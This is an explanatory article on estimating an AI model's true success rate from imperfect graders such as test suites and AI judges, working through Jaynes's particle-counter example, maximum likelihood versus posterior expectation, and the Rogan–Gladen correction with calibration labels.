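# Estimating model capability from imperfect detectors: maximum likelihood and Bayesian posterior expectation

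## What a count from an imperfect detector measures

Estimating capability from an imperfect detector means working out how often an AI model truly succeeds at a kind of task from a count that contains errors. The problem is older than AI. Physicists face it with particle counters, which register only some of the particles that pass through them, and epidemiologists face it with medical tests, which miss some sick people and wrongly flag some healthy ones. In AI evaluation, it arises whenever something has to decide whether an attempt succeeded. A benchmark score, for example, is the fraction of attempts accepted by a checking procedure that makes mistakes.

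A detector is any procedure that labels an attempt or an event "detected" or "not detected" (for a benchmark, pass or fail). Examples include a suite of software tests, an AI model acting as judge, a human grader, a classifier that flags a behaviour, and a particle counter. The raw score is the uncorrected proportion of attempts that the detector passes. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this proportion estimates the probability that a judge labels an answer correct, which generally differs from the probability that the answer is correct.

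### From capability to count

A model's true capability, θ, is the proportion of a stated population of tasks that it actually solves under stated conditions, such as one attempt per task with a fixed set of tools. The evaluator takes N tasks from that population, and the model solves n of them. The detector then passes c of the N attempts, so the raw score is c/N. The evaluator sees c but not n or θ.

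The count n depends partly on chance. A model with θ = 0.5 will usually solve between 40 and 60 tasks out of 100, but rarely exactly 50. Part of that spread comes from which tasks are on the test, and part from the model, which may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) split the variation in benchmark results into those two parts in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, gives an example from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but the table questions differed more from one another.

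The step from n to c is also random, and two numbers describe it. The sensitivity, φ, is the probability that the detector passes a true success. The false-positive rate, α, is the probability that it passes a true failure. (Many papers give the specificity, 1 − α, instead of α, and physicists call φ the efficiency of a counter.) Suppose a detector has φ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, and exactly 50 of 100 attempts truly succeeded. On average it passes 45 of the successes and 15 of the failures, for a count of 60, but the count often differs from 60 by about four in either direction.

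A test suite normally gives the same result every time it runs on the same program. The randomness comes from which solutions the model writes and whether the suite grades them incorrectly. Errors can therefore cluster by task. A task with bad tests can produce the same wrong result on run after run, and rerunning the benchmark will not average it away.

The particle counter is the simplest case of the chain. Allen Downey's *Emitter Detector Redux* follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in assuming a large number of nuclei, each with a small, independent chance of sending a particle through the counter each second. The number n that arrives in a second then follows a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of many individually unlikely events) with mean s, the strength of the source. The counter registers each arriving particle with independent probability φ. Here s corresponds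 to θ for a model, and there are no false passes.

### Errors in both directions

Missed successes make a score too low and false passes make it too high. Which effect wins depends on the model as well as the detector, since a detector can only miss successes that exist and can only pass failures that exist. The expected raw score is

φθ + α(1 − θ),

the successes caught plus the failures let through. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this equals θ at every level of capability only if the detector is perfect. They use the same error rates as the judge above, for which the two kinds of error cancel at θ = 0.75. Below that point the score is too high and above it too low: a model with θ = 0.5 gets 0.60 on average, and a model with θ = 0.9 gets 0.84. So the judge also squeezes models together, turning a real gap of 40 points into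 one of 24.

A raw score can therefore be nearly right by luck. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security holes in the add-on "skills" that extend AI agents, used a classifier that caught 52 of 63 vulnerable skills in a validation set and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 harmless ones. The classifier flagged 26.1% of skills overall, and correcting for its errors raises the figure only to 26.5%. The study attributes this small difference to the rarity of false alarms, but that seems to be only part of the explanation. With those error rates, missed vulnerabilities and false alarms cancel when about 25% of skills are vulnerable, which is close to the corrected estimate. If 60% had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 52%.

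### Test suites, AI judges and behaviour classifiers

SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, asks models to fix real issues from open-source projects. As OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, each problem comes with two sets of tests, and one of them consists of tests that fail on the unmodified code. The test suite is the detector, and it can err both ways. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the newer SWE-Bench Pro, found overly strict tests that demand details the prompt never mentioned and so reject working solutions, which lowers φ. It also found low-coverage tests that check too little of the requested feature and so pass incomplete work, which raises α. Human reviewers picked low coverage as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for an AI-assisted review. They judged 34.1% of the tasks broken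 in one way or another, against 27.4%. (Reviewers looking for broken tasks are imperfect detectors too.)

AI judges are used where nobody can write a decisive test. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judge one another's feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so φ was above 0.96 and α above 0.75. Overall accuracy obscured the high α because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with φ = 0.96 and α = 0.75 would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, but would give a score of around 86% to a model whose feedback was valid only half the time.

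For a behaviour classifier, a "true success" means only that the behaviour occurred, even though the evaluator may hope not to find it. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, warns that a high false-positive rate inflates the observed amount of authoritarianism. The judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, mostly made the opposite error. For three of the four, missed violations outnumbered false alarms in every configuration, and for the model Fanar the ratio reached roughly twenty to one under one prompt. These ratios of counts would change with the number of violations in the sample, so they do not give φ or α directly.

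Whether an error is a miss or a false positive depends on what is being counted. A judge that overlooks defects has low sensitivity as a detector of defects and a high false-positive rate as a detector of good work, so the defect count comes out too low and the quality score too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on AI judges of agents that carry out transactions, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported quality, not just report the rate alongside it.

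### Three different questions

People use a count to answer several questions, which are easily confused. One is how many of these attempts truly succeeded. This number is n, and with a perfect detector it equals the count, c. Another is what proportion of all such tasks the model would solve. This proportion is θ, and even a perfect detector leaves it uncertain because the tasks are only a sample. NIST makes a closely related distinction between benchmark accuracy, on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, across the broader universe of similar questions. The margins of error are wider for generalized accuracy, and two models may differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly in general. Generalizing beyond the questions asked also requires assuming that the test items represent the wider population, as Fiedler says of his own case study.

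The probability that a particular pass is real depends on the model's true success rate as well as on the judge. With the judge above and 50 true successes in 100 attempts, 45 of the 60 passes are real, or 75%. If a weak model has 10 true successes in 100 attempts, the same judge passes on average 9 successes and 27 failures, so only 25% of the passes are real.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect outside AI. Their detector scanned stock-index futures for price jumps that should mark economic announcements, and official records showed which announcements had happened. When every candidate date in the pool was genuine, none of the detections were false. The share of false detections was 9.0% when 82% of the dates were genuine, and 81.7% when about 10% were. Testing a detector on the all-genuine pool can't measure its false passes, because that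 pool contains no failures.

For code, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that project maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass the benchmark's tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. The estimate allows for the considerable noise in the maintainers' decisions. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had in fact merged. Some rejections concerned code quality rather than function, so whether a pass is real depends on the evaluator's definition of success, and α has no value without one.

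METR's appendix uses "false positive rate" for the share of passes that are false, whereas α is the share of true failures that the detector passes. For the weak model above, 27 of the 36 passes are false, so the rate in METR's sense is 0.75, while α is 27 out of 90 true failures, or 0.3.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Estimating the unknown θ from the count c starts with the likelihood, L(θ) = P(c | θ), which is the probability of the observed count as a function of θ. A high likelihood means that the count would be unsurprising if that value of θ were true, not that the value itself is probable. The maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂, is the value of θ that makes the observed count most probable, even if that value was implausible before the count was observed.

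A Bayesian estimate adds the base rate, which is how common each value of the unknown θ is in the group the case comes from. The base rate supplies the prior distribution, p(θ), which is roughly what a well-informed person would bet before seeing the count. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to total one gives the posterior distribution, p(θ | c), which is what the same person should bet after seeing it. The posterior expectation, E[θ | c], also called the posterior mean, is the average of θ over the posterior distribution. It is the best single guess when every possible value counts in proportion to its posterior probability. It usually lies nearer the base rate than the observed value does. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it is stronger when the data are weaker.

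The same definitions apply when n, or the status of a single pass, replaces θ, but the base rate then comes from a different source.

| Question | Unknown | Source of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many of these attempts truly succeeded? | n | What is known about θ |
| What proportion of all such tasks would the model solve? | θ | How comparable models have done on comparable tasks |
| Is this particular pass real? | Success or failure of one attempt | The proportion of true successes in the batch |

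### Two separate mistakes

One mistake is to treat the raw score c/N as the true value of θ. c/N is the maximum-likelihood estimate only if the detector is perfect (φ = 1 and α = 0). For the judge with φ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, 60 passes in 100 are most probable when θ is 0.5, so an evaluator who reports 60% has implicitly assumed a perfect detector. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or apply rough fixes such as combining the verdicts from several prompts. To correct the score properly, an evaluator needs a calibration set of cases with trusted labels to measure φ and α, and can then solve the expected-score equation for θ.

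An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates exactly and computes the maximum-likelihood estimate correctly can still make the other mistake, which is to ignore what was known beforehand about how common success is. In Jaynes's example, a counter that catches a tenth of the particles registers 15. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 150 particles, which corrects properly for the detector but leaves out the fact that the source is known to average 100 a second. The posterior expectation, which includes that fact, is 105.

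Fixing one mistake does not fix the other. If an evaluator chooses a careful prior but treats the raw count as exact, the posterior will still carry the detector's bias. The base rate matters little for estimating θ when there are thousands of attempts and a good, well-measured detector, because the likelihood is then so narrow that any reasonable prior barely changes the estimate. When the question is whether one particular pass is real, other attempts can help measure the base rate, but no number of them makes it irrelevant.

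## The particle-counter example: 150 by maximum likelihood, 105 by posterior expectation

The particle-counter problem isolates the mistake of ignoring the base rate, because it gives the counter's error rates exactly. It appears in a chapter on elementary parameter estimation in *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1995). *Fly papers and photon detectors* (Campbell-Ricketts, 2012) retells it as a riddle about photons, with the same numbers as before: a source of known strength s = 100, a detector with φ = 0.1, and 15 counts in one second. How many photons should we expect the source to have emitted in that second?

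The unknown is n, the number of photons emitted in that second. The riddle rules out dark counts (the detector's false passes) and dead time (a pause after each count when the detector can't register anything). Jaynes uses radioactive particles instead of photons, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Where 150 comes from

If n particles pass through the counter and each has probability φ of registering, the count c follows the binomial distribution:

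P(c | n) = [n! / (c! (n − c)!)] φᶜ (1 − φ)ⁿ⁻ᶜ

With c fixed at 15, this is the likelihood of n. To find its peak, compare the likelihood of each n with that of the number just below it:

P(c | n) / P(c | n − 1) = n(1 − φ) / (n − c)

The ratio is above 1 for every n below c/φ and below 1 for every n above it. So the likelihood climbs until n reaches c/φ = 15/0.1 = 150 and then falls. (At exactly 150 the ratio is 1, so 149 and 150 tie for the maximum.)

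This calculation doesn't use the source strength s, because once n is fixed, P(c | n) depends only on the counter. The maximum-likelihood answer therefore amounts to assuming that the counter caught exactly its average share of the particles in this second, and that the source produced the whole surplus.

The likelihood peak at 150 isn't sharp, though. The chance of registering 15 particles is about 10.8% if 150 went through and about 4.2% if 105 did, so the count is only about two and a half times as likely with 150 particles as with 105.

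To show why relying on such weak evidence is odd, Campbell-Ricketts imagines estimating the number of flies in Utrecht with a fly paper in his kitchen. It traps three flies on the first day and six on the second. If the catch is proportional to the population on average, the same reasoning implies that the city's fly population doubled overnight. That is implausible, since a difference of three flies on one strip could easily be luck.

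### Where 105 comes from

The posterior includes what we know about the source. Before the count, n has a Poisson distribution with mean s:

P(n) = e⁻ˢ sⁿ / n!

Bayes' theorem says to multiply this by the likelihood and rescale. The n! in the Poisson formula cancels the n! in the binomial formula. Dropping every factor that doesn't depend on n leaves

P(n | c) ∝ [s(1 − φ)]ⁿ⁻ᶜ / (n − c)!

which is again a Poisson distribution, this time for n − c, the number of particles that the counter missed. Its mean is s(1 − φ) = 90. The number emitted is the number seen plus the number missed, so

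E[n | c] = c + s(1 − φ) = 15 + 90 = 105.

A commenter on the post asked why the posterior is another Poisson distribution. If the total number of particles is Poisson and each particle registers independently, the numbers that register and go undetected are independent Poisson counts, here with means of 10 and 90. The expected number of undetected particles is therefore still 90 after 15 register, so the five extra counts raise the expected total by only five, to 105. The posterior has a standard deviation of √90, or about 9.5.

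The count favours 150 over 105 by about 2.5 to 1, as above. But a source that averages 100 particles a second emits 105 more than 50,000 times as often as 150. Together, these two pieces of evidence favour 105 by about 20,000 to 1.

The count varies because the source emits more or fewer particles than average and because the counter catches a larger or smaller share of them. The count has a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the counter and 1 from the source. So on average, a tenth of any surplus in the count comes from the source. Here the surplus is five counts, so the source's part is half a count, which corresponds to five extra particles at 10% efficiency.

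The same formula can be rearranged as a weighted average of the maximum-likelihood estimate and the base rate:

E[n | c] = φ(c/φ) + (1 − φ)s = 0.1 × 150 + 0.9 × 100 = 105

The posterior expectation shrinks the maximum-likelihood estimate toward the base rate, giving that estimate a weight equal to the counter's efficiency, φ. It equals the observed count if the counter is perfect (φ = 1) and the base rate if the counter detects nothing (φ = 0).

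### A simulation of 32,000 seconds

Campbell-Ricketts checked the answer by simulation. For each of 32,000 seconds, he drew the number of emitted photons from the Poisson distribution, then gave each photon a one-in-ten chance of registering. He kept both numbers so he could look up how many photons had been emitted in the seconds with a given count.

More than a thousand of the simulated seconds had a count of 15. The most common number of photons emitted in those seconds was 105, and the average also rounded to 105. No second in the simulation had 150 emissions, which isn't surprising because a source of this strength emits 150 or more photons in only about two of every million seconds.

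The simulation takes s = 100 and φ = 0.1 as given, just as the derivation does, so it doesn't test whether a real source or counter behaves that way. It does show that, under those assumptions, 105 is the answer for someone who sees a count of 15 and wants to be right on average across seconds with that count.

Maximum likelihood gives a total of 150 particles, 50 above the average, and posterior expectation gives 105, 5 above it. The order-of-magnitude difference that Campbell-Ricketts reports between the two methods applies to these surpluses, not to the totals.

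### Errors in both directions

Maximum likelihood does not systematically overestimate. If the counter registers only 5 particles, c/φ is 50, while the posterior mean is 5 + 90 = 95. With the average count of 10, both methods give 100. Each additional count raises the maximum-likelihood estimate by ten particles and the posterior mean by one. About once every six hours, the counter will register no particles in a given second. The maximum-likelihood estimate for that second is zero, even though a source this strong would almost never emit no particles in a second, while the posterior mean is 90.

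The estimate c/φ is unbiased for every value of n, so its overestimates and underestimates cancel over all seconds. In the seconds when exactly 110 particles were emitted, for example, the counter would register 11 on average, and c/φ would average 110. The posterior mean is biased for this n, since it would average only 11 + 90 = 101. But an observer at the counter doesn't know n, so they can't pick out those seconds. They can pick out the seconds with a count of 15, and for those c/φ is on average 45 too high.

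An unbiased estimate can also be inaccurate. For a given n, the count c has variance nφ(1 − φ), so c/φ has variance n(1 − φ)/φ. This averages 900 for this source, which makes the typical error of c/φ about 30 particles. The posterior mean's error is the difference between the number of missed particles and 90, which is typically √90, or about 9.5.

Someone who ignored the counter and answered "100" every second would have a typical error of 10. Using the posterior expectation reduces that error by only about 5%, and using the maximum-likelihood estimate, c/φ, triples it.

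The choice of method hardly matters with a better counter. At φ = 0.9, the typical errors are 3.3 for c/φ and 3.2 for the posterior mean. A count of 99, which is 10% above the average of 90, gives 110 by maximum likelihood and 109 by posterior expectation.

### When the strength of the source is unknown

So far the answer has leaned heavily on s = 100. Jaynes goes on to ask what happens when nobody supplies that number. The reasoning about missed particles still works. For any particular s, the expected number missed is s(1 − φ), whatever the count. If s is uncertain, we average over what the data say about it:

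E[n | data] = c + (1 − φ) E[s | data]

To use this, we need a prior for s. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats all strengths as equally probable. Given s, the count is a Poisson number with mean φs, so its probability is proportional to sᶜe^(−φs). Read as a distribution for s, this curve peaks at c/φ. It has a longer tail on the right than on the left, which pulls its mean up to (c + 1)/φ. A count of 10 therefore gives E[s] = 11/0.1 = 110, and

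E[n] = 10 + 0.9 × 110 = 109.

The maximum-likelihood estimate for the same count is 100, so the methods nearly agree. This is because a flat prior on s makes every value of n equally probable before the count, so the posterior for n is the likelihood rescaled, with the same peak. The remaining gap comes from reporting the posterior's mean instead of its peak. Which is better depends on how serious different errors are.

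Downey (2021) confirms these figures numerically in *Think Bayes, Second Edition*. He takes a grid of possible values of s and n, multiplies each pair's prior probability by the binomial likelihood, and averages. His posterior mean for n rounds to 109. He also tries the Jeffreys prior, which makes the probability of each s proportional to 1/s, so that a strength between 10 and 20 is as probable as one between 100 and 200. With this prior the posterior mean is 100, the same as c/φ. Jaynes doubted that the usual argument for the Jeffreys prior applied to s, but suggested trying it to see what happened. The two priors, both meant to express ignorance, give means that differ by 9 particles, which is small compared with the posterior standard deviation of about 31 under the flat prior.

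| Count | Maximum likelihood | Posterior mean, s known to be 100 | Posterior mean, flat prior on s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 59 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 109 |
| 15 | 150 | 105 | 159 |

Both posterior means in the bottom row come from the same count, counter and formula, so the difference of 54 particles is due entirely to knowing s. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior does not prevent the error in the original riddle, and for a count of 15 its estimate is further from 105 than the maximum likelihood estimate is.

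### Robots A and B

Jaynes liked to phrase problems in terms of a robot, an imaginary machine that reasons by the rules of probability from the information it is given. The next version of the counter problem, which Downey also works through, has two robots and a source hidden in another room. The counter registers 10 particles in the first interval and 16 in the second.

Robot A knows nothing about the source. For all it knows, people in the other room might be holding one source after another up to the window. Robot B knows only that the source is a long-lived radioactive sample in a fixed position. From this, B can infer that the source's strength is the same in both intervals, but not what that strength is.

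After the first count, both robots estimate 109, as above. For A, the second interval is a completely new problem, so it starts again from a flat prior:

E[s] = (16 + 1)/0.1 = 170

E[n] = 16 + 0.9 × 170 = 169

B can pool the two counts. Over two intervals the counter has registered 26 particles, and each unit of source strength contributes 0.2 expected counts instead of 0.1. So

E[s] = (26 + 1)/0.2 = 135

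and the expected number missed in either interval is 0.9 × 135 = 121.5. B's estimate for the second interval is 16 + 121.5 = 137.5. Its estimate for the first interval also changes, from 109 to 10 + 121.5 = 131.5.

A believes that the two intervals differed by 60 particles, and B believes that they differed by 6, which is the difference between the counts. Maximum likelihood applied to each interval separately gives 100 and 160, which matches A's difference. An experimenter who uses it this way on a stable source ignores the fact that the source is stable.

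The second count changes B's estimate for the first interval, even though that interval is already over, because the same source emitted the particles in both. The particles of the second interval didn't affect those of the first, but they carry information about that source. Downey describes the counts as causally independent but not logically independent. Jaynes makes the same point earlier in the book with urns full of coloured balls. If we know that several urns have identical contents, but not what the contents are, then we learn something about the others from each ball we draw from one urn. B's estimate for the first interval also becomes more precise, with its standard deviation falling from about 31 to about 26.

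With more intervals, B would learn the base rate from the counter itself. After a thousand intervals from a source of strength 100, it would know s to within about one particle per interval, and from a count of 15 it would estimate almost exactly 105. A would still estimate 159, however long it watched, because it assumes that no interval has any bearing on the next. That is a strong claim about the source, though it may look cautious, and it is false for a long-lived sample.

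### Is the maximum-likelihood answer a straw man?

Two commenters on Campbell-Ricketts's post objected that no competent statistician would answer 150. One of them called the post's account of maximum likelihood "a bit of a strawman". He had learned to write down the probability of n given the count and the source strength, then find its peak. Campbell-Ricketts accepted that no good statistician would make the mistake in so extreme a case, but said that several respected textbooks present maximum likelihood as the only technique needed for estimating parameters. He worried more about intermediate cases, where the mistake isn't obvious, and said that many experimental scientists do make errors of this kind in the lab. He names neither the textbooks nor the errors, so we can't tell from the comments how common the mistake is.

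The other commenter, writing as a frequentist, made a more technical case. In this problem n is itself random. The full probability of what happened is therefore

P(c, n | s) = P(c | n) × P(n | s)

and n appears in both factors. It is true that s has no effect on the count once n is fixed. But maximizing means varying n, and as n varies, P(n | s) varies too, so one isn't entitled to drop it. He evaluated the whole product by computer and found that it was largest at 104 and 105, which tied. This agrees with the derivation above, since a Poisson distribution with mean 90 has equal peaks at 89 and 90, and adding the 15 registered particles gives 104 and 105.

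Campbell-Ricketts replied that this was the Bayesian calculation, because the product of P(c | n) and P(n | s) is the numerator in Bayes' theorem. If the likelihood already included P(n | s), applying the theorem would wrongly multiply by it a second time. The commenter answered that his factorization was ordinary algebra, specific to neither school, and that if including P(n | s) was enough to make an analysis "Bayesian", the remaining disagreement was about terminology.

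The commenter seems right that they and Campbell-Ricketts differ little on the calculation itself. If "likelihood" means P(c | n), its maximum is at 150 (tied with 149), and Campbell-Ricketts has described the method correctly. If it means the joint probability of the count and the unknown, the maximum is at 104 and 105. Both think 150 is a bad answer for someone who knows s, and both get the good answer from the same product. The definition matters in practice mainly because the "maximum-likelihood estimate" in software and textbooks usually maximizes P(c | n), which leaves out the base rate unless the user includes it.

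The example also doesn't establish Campbell-Ricketts's broader claim that maximum likelihood succeeds only to the extent that it mimics Bayes' theorem. A frequentist can accept 105 because P(n | s) describes frequencies that anyone could check by watching the source. Frequentists and Bayesians disagree over quantities like s in the robots' problem, where the source has one fixed strength and a flat prior describes a state of knowledge instead of a frequency. The same applies to an AI model's true capability θ, so its base rate needs a separate argument.

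Even so, judging by the robots' numbers, the prior for s often seems to account for the smaller part of the disagreement. Suppose a frequentist accepts B's one fact, that the source is constant, but puts no prior on its strength. The maximum-likelihood estimate of s from both intervals is 26/0.2 = 130. The expected number missed per interval is then 117, so the estimates for the two intervals are 127 and 133, compared with B's 131.5 and 137.5. For the second interval, treating the source as constant lowers the estimate from 160 to 133, and adding the flat prior raises it by 4.5.

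## Measuring the detector's errors and correcting a score by maximum likelihood

The particle-counter riddle supplies the counter's efficiency and rules out false passes. Nobody supplies these facts about a test suite or an AI judge, so an evaluator has to measure φ and α before correcting a score. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a calibration set, which is a sample of attempts like those in the test.
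2. Label each of these attempts by a trusted method, such as careful human review, without looking at the detector's verdict.
3. Run the detector on the same attempts. Estimate φ from its verdicts on the true successes, and α from its verdicts on the true failures.
4. Put both rates and the raw score into the expected-score equation and solve for θ.
5. Attach an interval that allows for the limited number of test tasks and the limited number of labels.

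Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks, once each, and the detector passes 12, for a raw score of 30%. In the calibration set, the detector passed 95 of 100 true successes and 10 of 100 true failures, so φ is 0.95 and α is 0.10.

### Choosing which attempts to label

The calibration set has to include attempts that the detector failed. If evaluators label only the passes, perhaps because there are fewer of them (12 against 28 fails here) and the score counts them, the detector will have passed 100% of the labelled successes and 100% of the labelled failures, however accurate it is, so these rates can't be used to estimate φ or α.

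If the evaluator checks the 12 passes and finds that 9 are real, the model solved at least 9 of the 40 tasks. It might also have solved any number of the 28 that the detector rejected.

Labelling a few rejected attempts helps, but the estimates will still be wrong if the evaluator labels a smaller share of rejected attempts than of accepted ones and ignores the difference. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) gives an example in which 2,688 patients had a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Of these, 471 also had an angiography, the invasive test that settles whether a patient has the disease. The 471 included 427 of the 1,423 patients with a positive scan, but only 44 of the 1,265 with a negative one.

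Among the patients who had both tests, the scan caught 195 of the 200 with the disease and wrongly flagged 232 of the 271 without it. That suggests a sensitivity of 97.5% and a false-positive rate of 85.6%. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, scales each group back up to its full size:

- About 46% of the verified positives had the disease, which implies about 650 of all 1,423 positives.
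- About 11% of the verified negatives had it, which implies about 144 of all 1,265 negatives.

The scan therefore caught about 650 of 794 diseased patients, or 81.9%, and wrongly flagged about 41% of the healthy ones.

This corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five diseased patients among the 44 verified negatives, so its 95% interval is wide, from 68% to 93%. The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, disease did not affect who got angiography. Another method in Arifin and Yusof's tutorial does not require that assumption and gives an estimate of 71%.

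An evaluator of AI models usually decides which attempts get labels, and so can avoid the problem by labelling a random sample. The evaluator can also label a fixed fraction of the passes and a different fixed fraction of the fails, as long as both counts are scaled back up. If nobody labels any fails, the missing information has to come from somewhere else. Arifin and Yusof mention a Bayesian method for this situation, but it needs a prior.

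### Solving for θ

The expected raw score from the first section can be rearranged as

p = φθ + α(1 − θ) = α + (φ − α)θ.

A model that solves nothing still scores α on average, and each extra point of true capability adds φ − α points to the score. To recover θ from an observed score, subtract α and divide by φ − α:

θ̂ = (c/N − α) / (φ − α)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. Lee and colleagues apply it to AI judges in work they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

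For the 40 tasks it gives

θ̂ = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.20/0.85 = 23.5%.

This corresponds to about 9.4 true successes and 30.6 true failures. The detector would pass about 8.9 of the successes and 3.1 of the failures, for a total of 12 passes. So roughly a quarter of the passes are probably false, and the detector probably missed about 0.5 true successes.

The same estimate comes out of maximum likelihood when the evaluator knows φ and α. If the attempts are independent, each passes with probability p, and the likelihood is proportional to

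pᶜ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᶜ.

The slope of the log-likelihood is c/p − (N − c)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below c/N and negative when p is above it. So the likelihood is highest at p = c/N.

As θ goes from 0 to 1, p rises steadily from α to φ. If the raw score c/N lies between α and φ, exactly one value of θ makes p equal to it, and that value is the Rogan–Gladen estimate. If the raw score is below α, p exceeds it even at θ = 0, and the likelihood falls as θ increases, so the maximum is at θ = 0. If the raw score is above φ, the maximum is at θ = 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate is therefore the Rogan–Gladen estimate clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

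All this assumes that φ is larger than α. If they are equal, the detector passes successes and failures at the same rate, every model gets the same expected score, and no correction can recover θ.

### Impossible values

If the detector passes only 3 of the 40 attempts, the raw score is 7.5% and the formula gives −0.025/0.85 = −2.9%. The maximum-likelihood estimate is then 0.

A negative value means that the detector passed fewer attempts than the four it would falsely pass, on average, for a model that solves nothing. This can happen by chance, since a model with θ = 0 would get three or fewer passes about 42% of the time. Such a low count gives no evidence of true successes, but it doesn't rule out a few or prove that θ is 0. A model would still get three or fewer passes about 16% of the time at θ = 5%, and about 5% of the time at θ = 10%.

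Zero passes would be more suspicious. If α were really 0.10, even a model that solves nothing would have only a 1.5% chance of getting no passes. More likely, the detector gives false passes less often on these tasks than it did on the calibration set.

Cutting off the negative values has a side effect. For a model with θ = 0, the uncut estimates average zero, because those above zero and those below it cancel. After the cut-off they average about 2.2%. On a single score this hardly matters, but someone who averages the corrected scores of many weak models should average first and cut off afterwards. (A posterior expectation for the same 40 tasks would never be exactly 0, unless the prior ruled out every other value.)

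### The margin of error

With 40 tasks, a raw score of 30% has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/40), or 7.2 points. The correction divides the score by 0.85, which raises the standard error to 8.5 points. A less discriminating detector would raise it much more. For the judges of student feedback in the first section, φ is around 0.96 and α around 0.75, a difference of only 0.21, so the correction would multiply any error in the raw score by almost five.

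The figure of 8.5 points treats φ and α as exact. If they come from m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, their own errors add to the variance:

Var(θ̂) ≈ [ p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² α(1 − α)/m₀ + θ² φ(1 − φ)/m₁ ] / (φ − α)²

With 100 labelled cases of each kind, the standard error rises from 8.5 points to 9.0.

The three terms inside the brackets are 0.00525 for the test, 0.00053 for α and 0.00003 for φ. The small number of tasks accounts for about 90% of the variance, and more labels would barely reduce it. Most of the rest comes from α, because when a model usually fails, the detector has many chances to pass a failure and few to miss a success. The corrected score would be 18.8% instead of 23.5% if α were really 0.15, and 25.0% if φ were really 0.90.

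If a larger test of 4,000 tasks gave the same raw score, that score would have a standard error of only 0.7 points but would still be about 6.5 points too high. The corrected score would have a standard error of 2.9 points, nearly all of it from the labels. Even an unlimited number of tasks would only reduce this to 2.8 points.

Lee and colleagues turn this variance into a 95% interval, with an adjustment for small samples. They add about two imaginary passes and two imaginary fails to the test, and one of each to both groups of calibration cases. Then they recompute everything, move the centre slightly, and go 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Anything below 0 or above 1 gets cut off. With 100 labelled cases of each kind, their method gives these results for the 40 tasks:

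| Passes out of 40 | Raw score | Rogan–Gladen formula | Maximum-likelihood estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | −2.9% | 0% | 0% to 13% |
| 12 | 30% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 7% to 42% |
| 20 | 50% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 29% to 65% |
| 39 | 97.5% | 102.9% | 100% | 89% to 100% |

Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between successes and failures. When both error rates are small, the interval is shortest if

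m₀/m₁ ≈ (N/c − 1) × √[α/(1 − φ)].

The evaluator first labels a small pilot sample, for instance ten failures and ten successes, to roughly estimate the error rates. In the running example, the ratio of failures to successes to label is 2.33 × √2, or about 3.3, so 200 labels would be split into 153 failures and 47 successes. This split lowers the standard error only from 9.0 to 8.8 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 tasks. With a very large test, it would lower the standard error from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

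Evaluators cannot know which attempts are successes before labelling them, so to find 100 true successes from a model that succeeds 23.5% of the time, they would have to label about 425 attempts. Using a stronger model would reduce the labelling, but the detector may not make the same errors on that model's work.

### How the correction performed

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in simulations, using the judge with φ = 0.9 and α = 0.3, whose raw scores are too high when true capability is below 75% and too low when it is above. For each of 21 values of θ, they ran 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels. Intervals built on the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few values of θ. For example, when θ is 50%, the raw score averages 60% with a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its interval usually runs from about 57% to 63%. The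 corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every θ. They were also much wider, because the corrected score has a larger standard error, about 5.2 points at θ = 50%.

They then used real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They estimated each model's win rate, using the human votes as the truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six models, including GPT-4 and Claude-v1, they put a random 10% of the votes into a calibration set and estimated the win rate on the other 90%, repeating this for 100 random splits. The correction brought the average error closer to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, depending on the model.

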